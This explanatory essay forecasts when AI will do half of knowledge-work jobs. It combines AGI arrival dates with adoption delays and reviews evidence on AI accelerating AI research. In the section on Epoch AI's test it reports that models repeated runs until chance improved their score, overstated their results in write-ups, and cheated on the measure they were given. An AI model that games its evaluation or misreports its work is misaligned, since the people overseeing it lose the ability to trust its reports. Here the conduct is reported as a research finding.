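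Alexander expects regulation to loosen because AI will first prove itself in jobs that need no government approval. The cases above support a narrower claim, that evidence seems to persuade regulators when it comes from supervised use of the same system or from a place that allowed it earlier. A medical board would learn little about prescribing from an AI's record in bookkeeping. Vara collected its evidence by working alongside radiologists in the same job, and Waymo collected its own in Phoenix. This evidence is easier to collect in work such as radiology and legal research, where the law already lets AI assist and every check by a professional adds to the record, than in work where a ban prevents anyone from starting.

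Rules can also loosen without such evidence, as they did in Colorado and Brussels, and a serious failure can tighten them. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts think it is as likely as not to come by 2035. Firms could be handing over most of their work to AI around then. Regulators might respond by restricting systems that had nothing to do with the event, and a firm that had let its accountants go would find it hard to rebuild its accounting staff.

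## Putting the parts together into a date

A deployment date is a capability date plus a diffusion gap. If AI became able to do most knowledge work in 2032, and firms took another eight years to hand over half of it, the deployment date would be 2040. Nobody knows the capability date or the gap, so a forecaster has to add two ranges of possibilities, and the result is usually later than the sum of the two best guesses.

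### Adding a gap to a date

In June 2026, Scott Alexander published estimates for both parts in Astral Codex Ten. He puts the chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs less than three years after that point, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. For the ten-year figure, he started with the roughly 20 years he thinks the personal computer took to spread, then shortened it because AI has spread faster so far.

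Adding the two requires a full curve for each. For AGI, the simplest choice is to draw straight lines between Alexander's dates, taking each to mean the end of the year. The lines start in mid-2026, and the last quarter of the probability covers the 20 years after 2045. For the gap, a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve, fits both figures:

chance that the gap is shorter than *g* years = Φ(ln(*g*/10) / 1.785)

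Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The formula gives 50% for ten years and 25% for three. The chance that AI does half of knowledge-work jobs by a date *D* is then

sum over all arrival dates *t* of (chance that AGI arrives at *t*) × (chance that the gap is shorter than *D* − *t*)

For example, if AGI arrived at the end of 2034, there would be a 39% chance of deployment by the end of 2040. The table combines these chances across all possible arrival dates. Its last column uses a different curve for the gap between arrival and deployment, which keeps Alexander's two figures but assumes no gap lasts more than 20 years.

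| By the end of | AGI exists | AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | The same, if no gap exceeds 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 36% | 9% | 8% |
| 2035 | 52% | 20% | 19% |
| 2040 | 64% | 30% | 32% |
| 2045 | 75% | 39% | 50% |
| 2050 | 81% | 47% | 63% |

The median deployment date is about the end of 2052. Adding Alexander's medians gives 2044, but the combined curve puts the chance of deployment by then at only 37%.

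The 9% chance for 2030 is also easy to get wrong. Multiplying the one-in-four chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 by the one-in-four chance that the gap is under three years gives about 6%, but that leaves out two kinds of cases. AGI could arrive at the start of 2027 and take three and a half years to spread, and cases like that add 1%. It could also arrive after 2027 and spread quickly, for example arriving in 2029 and spreading within a year, which adds another 1.5%.

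### Why the medians don't add

Adding the medians of two independent bell curves gives the median of their sum, but this doesn't work for forecasts with a long tail of late dates. Suppose a project has two independent stages, and each takes one year with a probability of 60% and ten years otherwise. The median for each stage is one year, but both stages go quickly only 36% of the time, so the median for the whole project is 11 years, not two. Similarly, if either AGI or its adoption is very slow, deployment by 2044 requires the other to be fast enough to make up for it. AGI could arrive many decades after Alexander's median, but at most eight years before it.

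The median deployment date therefore depends heavily on the part of the gap's distribution that Alexander left unspecified. The lognormal curve implies a 25% chance that the gap lasts more than 33 years. Capping the gap at 20 years, while keeping both of Alexander's figures, makes the median date about seven years earlier, at the start of 2046.

Alexander gave no 75% figure for the gap because by then other changes, mainly superhuman AI, would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete. Alexander's median time from AGI to AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields is only four years, so AI would usually reach that level while firms were still adopting earlier systems. That makes a 33-year gap hard to believe unless governments insist on it, and the last column of the table is probably closer to Alexander's view.

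The calculation also assumes that the length of the gap is independent of when AGI arrives, but the two are probably related. AGI might arrive early because AI had taken over AI research, in which case it would soon be good enough to help firms install it. A government that feared AI might slow both its development and its use. Both of these possibilities would link an earlier arrival to a shorter gap. But a later arrival would give firms more years of practice with weaker systems, which would also shorten the gap.

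If earlier AGI always came with a shorter gap, we could add matching percentiles of the AGI date and the gap to get the deployment date. The chance of deployment by 2030 would then be 25% instead of 9%, and the median would be 2044. Alexander's most likely scenario also pairs early AGI with a fairly short gap. AGI arrives in 2031, and more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s. If the AGI date and the gap are independent, the chance of getting that far by the end of 2039 is only a little over one in four.

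### Delays in sequence and in parallel

The gap between capability and deployment consists of several delays. Delays that happen one after another add up, but if they run at the same time, the total is only as long as the longest one. If an accounting firm needs two years to connect its records and then three years to retrain its staff, it needs five years in total. If it can do both at once, it needs three years.

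When the lengths are uncertain, however, even simultaneous delays can mean a long wait. Suppose three independent obstacles each have an even chance of clearing within three years, and the chance of clearing stays constant from year to year. If work on all three starts at once, there is only a one-in-eight chance that they all clear within three years, and the median time to clear them all is 6.8 years. If they are worked on one after another, the median is 11.6 years.

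When delays follow one another, cutting a year from any of them brings deployment forward by a year. But if staff take two years to learn the system during the five years insurers take to cover AI's mistakes, better training won't bring deployment forward.

AI companies can work on most of the technical obstacles at the same time, so the one to two years needed for visual work mostly overlap with the two and a half years needed to reach 99% reliability. Adding the reliability delay to a capability date that already includes it would wrongly count it twice. An AI that gets one tax return in ten badly wrong isn't better than most accountants, so a forecast of when AI will outperform them should already include the time needed to fix this. Forecasters can legitimately count a chip shortage twice, because it affects both training before AGI and inference afterwards.

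The delays inside a firm are more sequential. Staff can't learn to check an agent's work until the agent has access to the files, and managers can't sensibly reorganise until they know which work the agent does well. Legal delays overlap with only some of these steps. A hospital can connect its records while a regulator studies the evidence, but it is unlikely to reorganise its radiology department before it has permission to let AI work alone.

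Some of this work can also begin before AGI exists. A firm that connects its files to today's agents won't need to do it again for better ones. If firms completed three years of an eight-year process before the capability date, the diffusion gap would be only five years. The gap can therefore be short even if adoption takes a long time, provided that weaker systems are useful enough for firms to start early.

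### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast a capability date is to extend a trend until it reaches human level. *METR Time Horizons* did this in early 2026, after METR's data showed the time horizon growing about tenfold a year instead of threefold. It set out three possibilities: benchmarks could reach their ceiling without AI becoming AGI, the fast pace could be temporary, or AGI could arrive in the late 2020s. The trend suggested a median of about three years until AGI.

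The post's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, as the one-off boost from reinforcement learning ran out. Growth hadn't slowed by November. Recent models' horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, and Kinniment and colleagues described AI's research abilities as improving rapidly. That is some evidence against the guess, though growth could still slow in 2027.

80,000 Hours extrapolates from a wider set of trends and expects a "digital worker" able to do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s. It puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at more than 50%. Because it expects growth in compute and research staff to slow, it thinks either AGI will arrive by around 2030 or AI will start to improve much more slowly. This would concentrate much of the probability in the next few years and spread the rest thinly over a long period. Alexander's forecast has a similar shape, with 25%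 in the first year and a half and the next 25% spread over the following seven years.

The weakest part of any such extrapolation is the choice of endpoint, because nobody knows what time horizon on software tasks would correspond to doing an accountant's job. An AI with a one-year horizon might be able to do nearly everything, or might still be unable to tell when a client was hiding something.

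### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, avoids part of this problem by forecasting a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally estimated the date from time horizons, but it was unclear how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

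Its update in mid-2026 therefore added two other ways to set the date. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

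Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These imply log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. They would take about 21 months and end in the spring of 2028.

Current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, but they may well have been too optimistic. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The Automated Coder would arrive in the summer of 2027 with the staff's figure and in early 2030 with METR's lowest figure. The difference between a 4% and a 300% speedup for programmers therefore moves the date by only two and a half years. The assumption that the doubling will continue matters more, since a ten-month doubling time would double the wait whatever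 the starting point.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo considers some reason for confidence. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group says its members tried not to look at the results while choosing, but that their existing views may still have influenced them. One member, Eli Lifland, had seen the simple model's results before setting the uplift figures.

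The group also has a partial track record. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, and it now estimates that actual progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If progress continues at 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Lifland had moved an earlier model's result from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unidentified mistakes, and now considers 2030 the better forecast. Lifland still adds time for such mistakes, and because a shortage of training data could slow progress.

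These forecasts give earlier dates than a deployment forecast would, for two reasons. They assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. And an Automated Coder would still have to help produce an AI that can do other jobs, including work that is much harder to check than code. Alexander says the AGI forecast in the worked example mostly follows this group's, though he prefers Lifland's later dates, so that forecast is not independent of the AI Futures Project's.

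### Personal judgement, and how often it changes

Most published dates, including those from the model above, ultimately depend on somebody's judgement. These judgements have changed quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The two forecasters' next update made only a small further change.

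Other forecasters changed their dates in the same way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks when 15 forecasters, including Kokotajlo, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the users of Metaculus, expect that machines could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, most of those that changed moved later, and only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier. Every forecaster who updated between January and April 2026 then chose an earlier date.

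The unanimity is weaker evidence than 15 independent measurements would be, because these people read the same results and often each other's forecasts. FutureSearch also admits that its definition is a bit of a stretch for some of them. The chart leaves out people who never publish a revised date, and they may be less impressed by recent progress. But the reversal within a few months shows how much the forecasts depend on the latest models. FutureSearch points out that forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next update, since anyone who expects to choose an earlier date in six months should choose it now.

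In late 2026 some individuals' AI timelines became very short. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

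Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an explosion of progress will lead AI to surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, puts that chance at more than 50%. They disagree mainly about what will happen when AI does the research that improves AI.

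### What AI already adds to AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

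The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

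METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and much of an accountant's work isn't well specified. News reports tended to omit that restriction. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year ago.

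Epoch AI's results from October look much less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a new training method, run the experiments and write up the results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on a graphics chip and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method from human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method.

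Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch AI accounted for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how original and useful the methods were. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper during training, still fell short of the human result. This suggests that carrying out the idea was difficult, as well as coming up with it.

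One test like this can't settle much, because it covered a single invention and didn't include the models released in November. The human method is also a published success, and most human teams given the same budget would probably fail to invent something as good. But the misleading write-ups are still an obstacle to automation, because a person has to check every result before anyone can build on it.

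The two findings are compatible because METR measured people working with AI and Epoch AI measured AI working alone. A company can go faster when agents write its code and run its experiments, even if people still choose the ideas and catch the false results. The difficulty is that this kind of help has a limit. If AI takes over a share *s* of research work and does it *u* times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed, then

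overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*u*)

If AI did half of the work instantly, research would go twice as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do at least 90% of the work. A comment on an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing personally, applies the same reasoning to programming. If work other than coding took half of researchers' time and remained a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double the code they produced.

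By this arithmetic, a doubling falls far short of an explosion. According to Patel's essay, Anthropic reported that by August its model Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development. Doing 26% of the work instantly would make the whole only 1.35 times as fast, although Claude presumably also helps with work it doesn't lead. But the share had been under 1% in February, and if it kept rising at anything like that rate, the limit on the speedup would disappear within a few years.

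### What divides Patel and Erdil

Patel mainly argues that AI research resembles the mathematics in which AI has advanced so quickly. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes its models better, which it can measure, whereas a mathematician often wants to understand why a result is true and may get limited use from a long list of proofs. Much progress has also come from combining existing ideas. Patel gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier. An AI that has read everything and never gets tired should be good at finding such combinations.

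One objection is that a company has to know what to measure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader argues that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measurements that a model can't cheat. Patel replies that researchers already have good general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

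The objection is stronger than Patel allows. Designing AI evaluations is the skill in question, and METR's tests suggest that models are still poor at it. Epoch AI's models also cheated on the measure they had. But people could keep choosing the measures while AI did everything else, and that might be enough for a large acceleration.

Patel still considers AI worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6, for example, can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit Patel's videos. But Patel argues that better learning methods would improve AI at every kind of work, as earlier ones did. If AI researchers could fit all the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year, the resulting model would be much better at editing videos and preparing tax returns, even if the researchers had only been trying to improve its scores on AI research.

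Erdil doubts that an intelligence explosion can happen with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. AI could supply millions of researchers, but they would all have to share the same chips to run their experiments. An explosion would require each improvement to make the next one easy enough that progress kept accelerating through many rounds, and Erdil thinks the evidence isn't strong enough to expect that. Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in the forecast, because nobody has seen what happens when there is far more research talent than compute.

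The strongest point in Erdil's favour is that METR and Epoch AI have measured only the beginning of the process. A company can double its pace by using up easy gains, and then find that its experiments take just as long as before. Patel's strongest point is that mathematics looked the same way until recently, with AI helping on small problems and failing at large ones. Neither argument shows how far the feedback would go. Some of Erdil's predictions can be checked fairly soon. He predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

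### How each view changes the example

Faster research would bring the capability date forward. Alexander's median is eight years after December 2026. If that median assumed the old pace, and all AI progress now went twice as fast, AGI would arrive around the end of 2030 instead of 2034. A speed-up of 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, would put it in the autumn of 2032. These shifts are probably too large, because Alexander's forecast already allows for some acceleration and METR's estimate doesn't cover work that is hard to specify. The limits on compute expected from 2028 would also delay AGI. If Epoch AI's result is a better guide to the next few years, the speed-up will stay near its present level and no explosion will bring the date much further forward.

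The table compares several views using fixed gaps of three and ten years, which are Alexander's 25% and 50% figures. Adding a fixed gap to a median date gives the correct new median, because every possible date moves by the same amount.

| Forecast | Capability date used | Deployment after 3 years | Deployment after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: AI probably surpasses every expert before 2029 | 2028 | 2031 | 2038 |
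| Patel: AI matches the best experts by 2030 | 2030 | 2033 | 2040 |
| 80,000 Hours: digital worker by the early 2030s | 2032 | 2035 | 2042 |
| Alexander: median for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 2037 | 2044 |
| Erdil: median for full automation | 2040 | 2043 | 2050 |

These forecasts describe different events, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Kokotajlo and Patel forecast something better than AGI as defined here, so AGI would arrive somewhat before their dates. Erdil's 2040 date is for full automation, which presumably includes physical work, so his date for knowledge work alone should also be earlier. If he means that machines will be doing all the work by 2040, no deployment delay should be added, and AI would be doing half of knowledge work well before then. The LEAP panel's experts give even odds of AGI by the late 2050s, which would put them far below the last row of the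 table.

Even so, assuming a gap of ten years instead of three delays the predicted deployment date by seven years, slightly more than the six years between Kokotajlo's and Alexander's capability dates. Someone who expects AGI in 2034 and a three-year gap would predict deployment in 2037, a year before someone who expects AGI in 2028 and a ten-year gap. People who see AI as normal technology would expect a gap of more than ten years.

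The disagreement about an explosion matters most if a very capable AI would also shorten the gap between AGI and deployment. Suppose an explosion would produce AGI by the end of 2029, and that without one there is a 10% chance (an invented figure) of AI doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2035. Alexander's curve for the gap gives a 39% chance of deployment within six years of AGI. Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion then implies a 16% chance of deployment by the end of 2035, while a 50% chance like Kokotajlo's implies 24%. If the AI could help to install itself, and this raised the chance of deployment within six years to 80%, the figures would be 24% and 45%. Erdil could therefore reach the 24% that Kokotajlo's estimate implies on Alexander's curve without changing any views on AI research, by becoming more optimistic about how quickly firms would put a very capable AI to work.
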